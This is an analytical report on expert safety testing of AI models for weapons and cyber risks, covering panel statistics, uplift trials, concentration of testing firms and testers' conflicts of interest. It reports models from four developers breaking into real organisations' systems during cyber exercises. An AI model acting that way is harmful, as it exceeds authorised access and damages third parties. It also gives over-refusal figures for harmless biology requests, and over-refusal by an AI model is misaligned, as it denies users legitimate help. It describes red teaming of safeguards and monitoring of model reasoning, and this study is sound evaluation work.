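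The biologists' ratings may also be less reliable on subjects they know less well. Several of those who tested Mythos Preview noticed that it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. A larger panel could include a second specialist in each subject to check for such errors.

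*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the human tests of that model might have involved fewer than ten experts. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but thought this level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another commentary, said that testing for this threshold had drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" because the models keep getting top scores on the formal ones.

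### What a small panel can show

Suppose ten specialists probe Heron, the invented model from earlier, and none finds a serious capability. How much this should reassure the company depends on how likely each specialist was to find such a capability if Heron had it.

Call that chance p. The chance that one specialist misses the capability is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent specialists all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with ten failures, we look for the value at which ten failures would happen only 5% of the time:

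(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten specialists test a model and none finds a given capability, the 95% upper bound on the share of comparable specialists who could find it is 1 − 0.05^(0.1), or about 26%. If the share were 26%, a panel of ten would still miss the capability one time in 20. With 50 specialists, the bound falls to about 6%.

| Specialists who found nothing | 95% upper bound on the share who would find it |
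|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the specialists work independently, that the developer picked them at random from the group it cares about, and that they all have the same time, tools and version of the model. It also assumes that any specialist who came across the capability would recognise it. Real panels break all of these assumptions to some degree. Specialists with similar training tend to miss the same things, so ten of them may find only as much as four or five independent ones would. But a developer that picks the best people may learn more from ten than the formula suggests.

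The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If ten specialists find nothing in seven hours each, at most about 26% of similar people would probably find something in seven hours. The share who would find something in 70 hours could be much higher, and a real attacker may have months. The probability that Heron is dangerous also depends on other evidence, so it is not the same as the bound.

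Small panels can still answer some questions. Anthropic's rule for novel weapons requires at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, to give a 4. If 13 biologists tested Mythos Preview, the smallest number that fits "over a dozen", and none gave a 4, the upper bound on the share of comparable biologists who would give one is 21%, below the required third. If the true share were a third, the chance that all 13 would give less than a 4 would be only about 0.5%. The biology panel was therefore large enough for Anthropic's rule, provided its members judged independently.

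The chemistry panel had only two chemists, who couldn't have met the minimum of three by themselves even if both had given a 4. The panel for Mythos 5.1 had three chemists, but if a third of comparable chemists would have given a 4, a panel of three would include no one who would do so about 30% of the time.

A small panel is much better at showing that a capability exists than at showing that it doesn't. OpenAI's cyber specialists needed only one working attack on a hardened browser to show that Astra could produce one. A biologist who finds a worrying answer can usually offer only a judgment, which colleagues may dispute. This helps explain why a cyber test with little documentation could support a firm conclusion while a larger biology panel left doubt.

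### OpenAI's 2024 biology trial

Small numbers also caused a public argument over one of the first large trials of this kind. In early 2024, OpenAI published an experiment with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use GPT-4. Each worked alone to find the information needed to carry out a defined biological scenario, and outside evaluators scored the answers.

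GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

Critics objected to that standard. OpenAI had made several comparisons, which raised the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. Researchers often correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. With ten comparisons, for example, a common correction lowers the cut-off for significance from 5% to 0.5%. According to Walsh (2024), the result would have been significant without OpenAI's correction.

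The correction is a standard way to avoid false alarms, but it makes a real effect easier to miss, which is usually the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. A larger trial would have made the argument over the correction less important. But halving the margin of error would have taken about four times as many participants, or 200 biologists with PhDs instead of 50. Walsh added that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, and that a study also has to pay for recruitment, design, analysis and specialists to evaluate the answers.

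Walsh raised other objections that more participants would not have solved. The trial used a single scenario, which may not represent others. Its scoring gave no credit for correct steps after a missed one, so someone who missed an early step could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. The trial also tested only whether people could find information, not use it.

Later trials dealt with some of these problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* moved the work into a physical laboratory. Anthropic's virology trial counted the specific errors that would ruin a protocol, which shows where people fail as well as how often. Anthropic would consider the result notable only if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these critical failures, a threshold that did not depend on statistical significance. The model clearly helped, since the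 Mythos Preview group did better than the internet group, but its average of 4.3 was still far above the threshold. Earlier, OpenAI's critics and defenders had argued mostly about whether GPT-4 helped at all.

Anthropic's trial was much smaller than OpenAI's. Its comparison of 18 people detected a difference only because the difference was large. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model might have been a worse assistant, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, chance could explain the gap.

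### What developers leave out of their reports

If a report leaves out details of a test, readers may not be able to tell how thorough the test was. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation of the results.

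Several criteria cover the measures of depth. If humans graded the answers, developers should describe the graders and report how much they agreed. If humans took the test, developers should describe who they were, how they were recruited and how well they did. Developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

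*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three authors settled the differences, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were each met partly or fully by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or said concretely what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong.

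Individual reports did much worse than the best practice across all three companies. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its benchmarks and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These companies were among the most open in the industry, since some others had published too little to compare.

The clearest gap in the use of specialists was in human baselines. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not how capable the model was. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the same six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test, but the added scores still suggested expert-level performance rather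 than just modest progress. Adding them required no new expert time, because other researchers had already collected most of the scores.

Small differences in a test's format can hide progress too. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose one correct answer. When SecureBio made them identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The standard covers only benchmarks, not expert probing or uplift trials, which take the most specialist time and are where the 2026 cards have the largest gaps. So a developer could meet every criterion without stating how many hours its biologists spent with the model.

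### Why the tests stay shallow

There is some direct evidence that developers lack specialists. *chat gpt* (2025), a blog post that appears to reproduce an OpenAI statement on biology, states that "most expert red teamers lack biorisk domain expertise". The Frontier Model Forum has called the combination of skills scarce. But a shortage may not be the reason a particular test was shallow, since the developer might not have tested more deeply even with twice as many specialists.

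Limited expert time probably did not much restrict the depth of SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to the model from 2 to 9 April, a period with six weekdays. Its three biologists could have spent 144 hours on the model if they had worked full time, but they spent 22. They may have needed the rest for benchmarks, analysis or other projects. The model's refusals were a more obvious obstacle. OpenAI had switched off its outer content filter, but the model still declined many questions in the specialities of two of the biologists, who therefore found it hard to measure how much it knew. More virologists would have met the same refusals. By the time SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI was also providing versions without these safeguards, so the tests could go deeper without more biologists.

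When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how easily monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, its main limit was time, which it said restricted the depth of its analysis. It could not complete the part in which the model works through long tasks. This was not a weapons test, but time ran short even though AISI has skilled staff and close relations with OpenAI.

The way OpenAI reached Astra's cyber rating also suggests that time matters. After failing to rule out the Critical level in August, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, ran more evaluations and concluded that the model met the threshold. The company did not mention hiring new specialists. In-house experts are easiest to find in cyber, though, so extra weeks might help less in a field where the company has none.

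McCaslin and colleagues also blamed commercial schedules, which often put in-house teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure. Short schedules and a shortage of people make each other worse. Suppose a developer wants 240 hours of expert probing from consultants who can each spare five hours a week. It needs four consultants if it has 12 weeks, but 24 if it has only two. A field with ten suitable people could staff the first schedule but not the second.

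A lack of money does little to explain why testing at the largest companies is shallow. At $100 an hour, SecureBio's 22 hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $2,200. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. If an hour on that chip costs $1, which is only an assumption, that computing cost $200,000, enough to buy 2,000 hours of specialist time, about 90 times what SecureBio spent. Even if the rarest specialists charged ten times as much, the same sum would buy 200 hours. Cost is a more serious limit for governments and non-profits. Walsh pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's lowest pay for some safety jobs was above the top of the standard federal pay scale, and that researchers with independent funding did not automatically get access to unreleased models.

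Some tests are narrow because the developer designed them that way. OpenAI used biology as an indicator for chemistry because of its priorities, and would have done so even with more chemists available. In the browser and operating system tests, OpenAI told its security experts not to give Astra any ideas or influence its direction, to find out what the model could do alone. This made the result more convincing as evidence of autonomy. However, the test did not measure what a skilled attacker could achieve by working with the model, even though most vulnerability research with AI agents is done jointly with a human.

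Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about a test more than it limits the test itself, except in nuclear testing, where it restricts who may do the work. OpenAI withheld its detailed biological scenarios because they could help an attacker, but shared them with selected outside experts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this approach, provided that an independent organisation sees the missing details and publishes a statement about them. But the number of specialists and the hours they worked would not help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to omit them from a published report.

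The shortage of specialists matters most for the hardest judgments. On Anthropic's scale, a 4 means that the model offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. A rater needs to know the field extremely well to recognise such an insight, and more time would not give an ordinary virologist that knowledge. Nor, probably, would more time allow ordinary synthetic chemists to replace Anthropic's chemists, who had extensive defensive expertise in chemical weapons synthesis, a much rarer background.

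In ordinary laboratory biology and most cyber testing, schedules, access and the developer's own choices seem to limit the depth of testing more than a shortage of specialists does. The evidence is a handful of cases, mostly from one company. Developers could settle the question by publishing how many specialists they approached, why some declined, and how many days passed between the first testable version and the release.

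### When a shallow test is enough

When a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, it can assume that it has and apply the required safeguards. Deeper testing might then not change its decision. Anthropic cannot say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but it treats the model as if it does. It says it may spend less time determining whether a model needs safeguards that are already in place. OpenAI likewise treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, after three of four tests exceeded their warning levels.

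In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for taking the same approach with ChatGPT Agent. It described the High rating, given without definitive evidence of risk, as the kind of precaution that is essential for reducing risks from new technologies. This policy is a good reply to the complaint that a panel of 13 can't rule out a capability, because it doesn't require the panel to do so.

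The policy inconveniences legitimate users. In a SecureBio test of Astra's safeguards, the model answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One company's customers may tolerate this. Safeguards at higher thresholds can be much more burdensome because they may restrict the developer's own research or delay a release for weeks, so companies have more reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting them. Anthropic took a middle course with Mythos 5.1, concluding that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold but still restricting access to its most sensitive biology abilities.

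Precaution also works only if the developer can keep the safeguards in place. Once a company releases a model's weights publicly, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company can't take the release back. Assuming the worst about such a model would mean not releasing it, and that decision again depends on how much the testers know.

Even for a model that stays on the developer's servers, specialists still have to check that the safeguards work. In the same test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had noted with the earlier model that the answers that get through vary widely in risk, so someone who knows biology has to read the answers to the remaining 17% and decide which matter.

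## Repeated reliance on the same experts and firms

Several AI developers get their weapons and cyber testing from the same few organisations. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes SecureBio, Cai's employer, as "one of the few organizations working at this intersection" of biology and AI evaluation.

Concentration means that a few people or organisations supply most of the specialist judgment behind decisions about risk. One firm may test models for many developers, or developers may share a benchmark even if they have never hired the people who wrote it. A small group may also write the threat models, tests and grading rules, perhaps while working for different organisations.

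Relying on the same firm, the same benchmark or the same circle of experts causes different problems. If a firm closes, its clients lose their testers, but a benchmark stays usable after its developers have moved on. If a circle of experts is wrong about how attackers work, the mistake could outlast both the firm and the benchmark, because the same people would build it into the next test.

### Who works for whom

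SecureBio has the widest reach in biology. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), written by its executive director and its director of AI, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk policies. A developer can cite a test without hiring anyone, but SecureBio has also licensed tests to several developers and assessed models before release. It has a research contract with CAISI, the American government institute.

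Its best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which requires models to work out why a laboratory experiment went wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three benchmarks that appeared most often in developers' model reports. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A flaw in a popular benchmark would therefore probably mislead Google DeepMind the most about its models.

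Anthropic has used several biology contractors. The *SecureBio* entry in a third-party index of the Claude Mythos Preview system card lists SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science as joint developers of a set of long virology tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Deloitte also graded an Anthropic uplift trial in 2025, and two talent marketplaces, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants. Deloitte bought its expertise in this field when it acquired substantially all the assets of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm whose staff moved to Deloitte. It announced the acquisition in April 2024 (Deloitte, 2024).

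Nemesys Insights, Amazon's main contractor for weapons risk, helped Amazon both set its assessment criteria and evaluate its model, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

The common supplier in cyber testing is Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs. Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it. Meta has used it too. According to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, the company also helps the UK government vet the cyber abilities of leading models.

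| Organisation | Field | AI developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cite its tests; some also license tests or hire it | United States, European Union |
| Deloitte (with Gryphon's former staff) | Biology | Amazon, Anthropic | – |
| Signature Science | Biology | Anthropic | – |
| Nemesys Insights | All CBRN fields | Amazon | European Union |
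| Irregular | Cyber | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | United Kingdom |

A dash means only that the published accounts of AI testing mention no such client. The table leaves out specialists whom developers employ or hire directly, such as the members of Anthropic's expert panels, so it makes the field look more concentrated than it is. But it could also hide some concentration, because developers and firms rarely name individual testers. The same virologist could advise two of these organisations without readers knowing.

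### The European Union's CBRN consortium

The European Commission has hired one group to do nearly every job in CBRN testing. The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models and needs outside help to assess them. If an assessment shows a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it or can restrict the model's availability.

The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks, including CBRN and cyberattack, and the sixth covers software for running tests. For each risk, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what thresholds to set. It then builds new tests that stay private to the Commission, adds existing public ones, and writes a standard procedure for assessing and reporting risk. The Commission can also order red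 teaming and uplift studies, and receives regular briefings on new developments.

In February 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI announced that it would lead the CBRN work for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists its partners as SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors provide threat modelling (GovAI), CBRN expertise (Nemesys Insights) and test engineering (Equistamp). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation.

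SecureBio (2026) listed four jobs for itself: supplying ready-made tests, writing new ones for threats that existing tests miss, checking quality and collecting expert baselines, and building the system that runs the tests. The ready-made tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, so the regulator will judge models partly by a test that their developers already use. If a model scores poorly on it, the same result will reassure both the developer and the regulator.

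SaferAI also scores developers' safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of these policies on 65 criteria while working at SaferAI, and gave scores from 8% to 34%. They adapted the criteria from an approach whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the ratings. SaferAI now belongs to the group that will help the Commission choose its thresholds. Few people can have studied these policies as closely as SaferAI's staff, so the Commission had good reason to want their help. But one small organisation's view of good risk management will now influence both the public ratings and the regulator.

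The Commission has some protection against a narrow view. AI Office staff will take part in the workshops, the six organisations have different specialities, and developers won't see the new private tests. How much these measures help depends on whether anyone at the workshops disagrees with the consortium's assumptions and knows enough biology or chemistry to challenge them.

### Why agreement among connected experts is weaker evidence

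If ten specialists make unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out when a developer averages their ratings, because some specialists overrate the AI model's danger and others underrate it. But if all ten learned from the same threat model, and it exaggerates how hard one step is, they will all tend to underrate the danger, and averaging won't correct the error.

Statisticians measure this effect by working out how many independent judgments a group is worth. Suppose each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

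σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent experts, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number of independent judgments is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. As the number of experts grows, the equivalent number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones.

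| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Where specialists are scarce, it may therefore be better to look for people who differ from the current experts than to add more who resemble them. Two experts whose errors correlate at only 0.1 are worth 2/1.1, or about 1.8, independent judgments, the same as ten whose errors correlate at 0.5. Ten experts chosen in pairs from five firms would be worth about 4.3 if the correlation were 0.5 between colleagues and 0.1 between people at different firms.

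These calculations assume that all the experts are equally accurate. Ten closely connected virologists could still give a better answer than two unconnected people who know little virology, so a developer that hired weaker specialists for the sake of variety could end up with a worse test.

Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of specialists who test AI models, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring it is hard because an error is the difference between a rating and the truth, and nobody knows exactly how much a model would help a real attacker. The spread of a panel's ratings doesn't reveal the correlation either, because a shared mistake that moves every score in the same direction can leave the scores just as scattered. The three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 disagreed even though the same developer chose them, but they could still have shared such a mistake.

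Researchers could estimate the correlation by showing specialists laboratory plans that other scientists had already tried and asking which ones worked. If colleagues got the same plans wrong more often than specialists from different firms did, their errors would be correlated. Specialists might make different mistakes about weapons than about ordinary experiments, so this would give only a rough estimate.

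### What a shared threat model can miss

A mistake in a threat model can carry over into every test that specialists base on it. Suppose the specialists advising the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, believe that novices nearly always fail in the laboratory. So they write troubleshooting problems and penalise laboratory errors when grading. Heron does badly on these tests, but it is very good at helping a group divide up the work, recruit people with the missing skills and recover from setbacks, which nobody has tested. If the company hires a second firm that uses the same threat model, it will probably get the same reassuring result and may treat it as confirmation.

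A shared threat model could also lead everyone to assume a lone attacker when a team is more likely, or an attacker who uses one AI model when a real attacker could use several. Mueller and Donoughe made the combined use of multiple models a priority for SecureBio's work on safeguards in 2026. They also called it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, and that uncertainty affects every developer that uses the same benchmark.

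SecureBio writes tests for AI models and has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics so that they can remove such material before training. If its staff overlooked a topic, it could be missing from both the list and the tests. The model would then learn the material, and nobody would check whether it had. A second organisation would be more likely to notice the omission if it wrote its tests without seeing the list.

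Developers' policies offer little protection against such gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they focus on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. Outside testers provide this protection best when their assumptions differ from the company's and from each other's. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argued for letting any user, journalist or well-meaning hacker report flaws. Such people could find a lot when testing for cyber risk or attacking safeguards, even without special knowledge of weapons. The approach suits biology and chemistry less well, because a public invitation to look for dangerous answers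 could spread them.

### One faulty test, four developers

The open internet connection in Irregular's hacking exercises affected other developers besides OpenAI, and their models also attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had done this, the earliest in April. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents in early August, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

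Irregular confirmed that all four announcements concerned the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, although Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. Either way, four announcements about one supplier's test environment were much weaker evidence about AI models in general than four independent failures would have been, though readers could easily have mistaken them for four separate signs that AI models were getting out of control.

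This case shows how a fault in a test environment can spread and how hard it can be for clients to see, but it is not evidence of whether specialists share mistaken judgments. In August a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients had the same problem. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the firm's spokesperson would not "go into further details". Google's confirmation came about six weeks later.

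Sharing a supplier also helped in one respect. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so each client could easily have missed its own. Once Anthropic found the problem and reported it, Irregular could fix the exercise for everyone and warn its other clients. Four separate suppliers might not have made the same mistake, but a supplier that did might have taken longer to discover it.

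Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and OpenAI reported that Irregular had paused the affected evaluations. OpenAI's interruption seems to have been short, because Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in time for its release weeks later.

Irregular doesn't appear to have lost business. In Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), its co-founder Omer Nevo said that its work with the leading developers had expanded over the past year. The clients may be satisfied with the repairs, or they may have few alternatives. 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report based on a CNBC story, quotes Sundeep Bhimireddy, the head of another AI company, who named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as among the few organisations with the technical ability to run such tests.

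### When a firm is busy, bought or cut off

Irregular has 50 employees and usually has to finish an evaluation within two or three days. It can run thousands of simulations in that time because its testing is mostly automated. Biologists who question a model by hand can't speed up in the same way. If three developers each want 40 hours of expert probing from the same firm in the same week, and its four biologists each have 25 hours free, the firm is 20 hours short. At least one developer must then accept a shallower test, wait or find someone else.

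Adding a second firm doesn't always help. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, and that they often have to share one connection with a cap on its use. Two firms on the same connection could slow each other down.

A testing firm can continue its work after being acquired. After buying Gryphon Scientific, Deloitte tested Amazon's first Nova models and worked for Anthropic. But Deloitte has about 460,000 employees, according to Anthropic's announcement of their partnership, so AI testing can be only a tiny part of its business. If Deloitte moved the former Gryphon staff to more profitable work, its AI clients would lose people who are hard to replace. An AI developer that bought a testing firm would cause a bigger problem, because its rivals would be unlikely to give the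 firm access to their unreleased models.

A firm can also lose access to the models. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Losing one client would hurt a firm with four less than a firm with only one. But if a firm lost all four, for example after a serious leak, four developers would need new testers at the same time.

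### The case for using the same people again

Using one test for many models makes the results comparable. If Heron scores 60% on its own company's virology test and a rival scores 45% on a different one, nobody can tell which is better at virology. Epoch AI considers benchmarks the only type of biological evaluation whose results are easy to compare numerically across developers and over time.

Reusing a test also saves the time of scarce specialists. SecureBio's virology baseline took 36 virologists, so five developers building separate tests with baselines of that size would have needed 180. Reuse can also save money on cyber tests. The evaluation company EquiStamp, which also works for the EU consortium, was considering a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would use undisclosed software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000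 to $100,000. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and five developers with separate tests would pay a total of $5 million to $10 million.

Experience with a particular system helps testers find less obvious weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two government institutes tailored attacks to the company's defences and built software that improves an attack automatically. Testers new to the system would have had to spend part of their time learning how the defences worked.

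Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Each person who writes a difficult weapons question, or reads a correct answer from a model without safeguards, learns something that could be dangerous if it leaked. In the example of the five developers, building separate tests would expose 180 virologists to such material, while a single test would expose 36. A small group that has handled this material for years probably also makes fewer mistakes with it. But one firm that stores questions and results for several developers is a more valuable target for thieves than any one of five firms that each hold less.

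Most of these benefits come from reusing tests and the people who run them, and don't require the same people to write every threat model. Threat modelling is also an easy place to add variety, because it needs no access to an unreleased model and can take only a few days, as OpenAI's workshop with 25 specialists did. A developer could keep SecureBio's test for comparison and ask people with no connection to SecureBio which dangers it leaves out. More people would then see sensitive ideas about how attacks might happen, so the developer would still have to choose those people carefully and limit their number.

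### What would show harm

So far there is no public example of a tester unconnected to the usual ones finding a dangerous ability that they missed, but hardly anyone has set up a test that could produce one. Developers would have to compare second teams from the usual firm with second teams from elsewhere, giving both the same model, time and tools. The comparison is needed because any second team may find something the first overlooked, even if it comes from the same firm.

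Suppose developers did this for 20 releases, using an unconnected second team for ten and a second team from the usual firm for the other ten. If the unconnected teams found a serious missed ability in six releases and the usual firm's teams in two, that would suggest harmful blind spots, although with so few releases the gap could still be chance. If both found about the same number, variety would matter less, and the better remedy would be more testing by anyone qualified. Such a trial would use a lot of scarce expert time. It would take less to start by having unconnected specialists review old threat models and recording which of their objections the original authors accepted.

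The operational risks would be easier to document. Without helping attackers, developers could publish how often a firm turned them down, how often they shortened a test because the testers were busy, and how long they took to find a replacement.

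## Conflicts of interest among specialist testers

A firm that tests the same developer's models at every release has a conflict of interest, because it has a stake in being invited back. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, also counts conflicts that are only apparent. Its *Declaration of interests* for its own expert assessors covers anyone whose judgment in one role "is, could be, or is seen to be impaired" by another role or relationship.

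Suppose the company that makes Heron, the invented model from earlier, pays a chemist to rate it. The fee gives the chemist a conflict of interest, which is stronger if the chemist depends on the company for half their income. The rating is biased if the chemist sincerely gives Heron a 2 out of 4 but would have given the same model a 3 had it come from an unknown company, and it is dishonest if the chemist believes 3 is right and writes 2. A chemist with no conflict of interest can also be biased, and might underrate Heron after 20 years of watching syntheses fail. Chemists can disclose fees and financial dependence, but they can't disclose a bias they haven't noticed.

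### From access and income to softer findings

The argument that these conflicts weaken safety testing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testers need income and access to unreleased models.
2. Developers control both.
3. Testers have few other places to get them.
4. So testers have a reason to soften or withhold findings that a developer would dislike.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues wrote in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies could have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Their conclusion is only about the incentive, which could exist even if every tester resisted it.

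Firms need the income more than individual specialists do because they have salaries to pay. On the terms that GPT-4's testers had, a professor who was never invited back would lose a few thousand dollars. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and that philanthropic money is unpredictable. Both firms and individuals also need developers to give them access. Anyone can test a model after its release, but their findings then come too late to delay it, and the public never gets the helpful-only version.

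According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who may test a model and in what form, and researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the auditing researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

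Testers may not get the access a company has publicly promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

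Developers have less control over a tester's income when some or all of it comes from governments. SecureBio has government contracts in the United States and Europe, and taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. A tester with several sources of income can afford to lose one client, though it would still lose access to that client's models.

### Can scarce experts refuse bad terms?

The third premise is the weakest. Testers have few alternatives because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, but those companies also have few alternatives if only a few people can test the models for biological risk. Demand for testers is also growing. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Scarce experts should therefore be able to insist on good terms.

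Specialist testers' bargaining power depends on what the developer would do without them. If the law or a regulator requires an outside test, a developer that can't find another qualified tester has to negotiate. If the test is voluntary, the developer can use its own staff or skip the test, and the expert loses the work. The National Nuclear Security Administration has strong bargaining power because no private firm can replace its classified testing. A civilian virologist has much less on ordinary laboratory questions because there are thousands of others.

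There is some evidence that testers can set terms. Some of OpenAI's assessors decline payment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, refuses grants from companies it evaluates. SecureBio does not let developers remove unfavourable findings from its reports. These are established organisations, though, and an individual consultant may not know which terms to ask for. One of the contract excerpts OpenAI has published makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester bound by it could not tell another tester what terms they had obtained.

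Testers also have reasons to be strict. Governments and other clients have little use for a tester known to be lenient, and alarming findings can create demand for more testing. Some critics suspect testers of exaggerating the danger. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people think AI could cause a catastrophe. Developers' control over access and income gives testers a reason to be lenient, but nobody has shown that it outweighs their reasons to be strict.

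### Payment and the next contract

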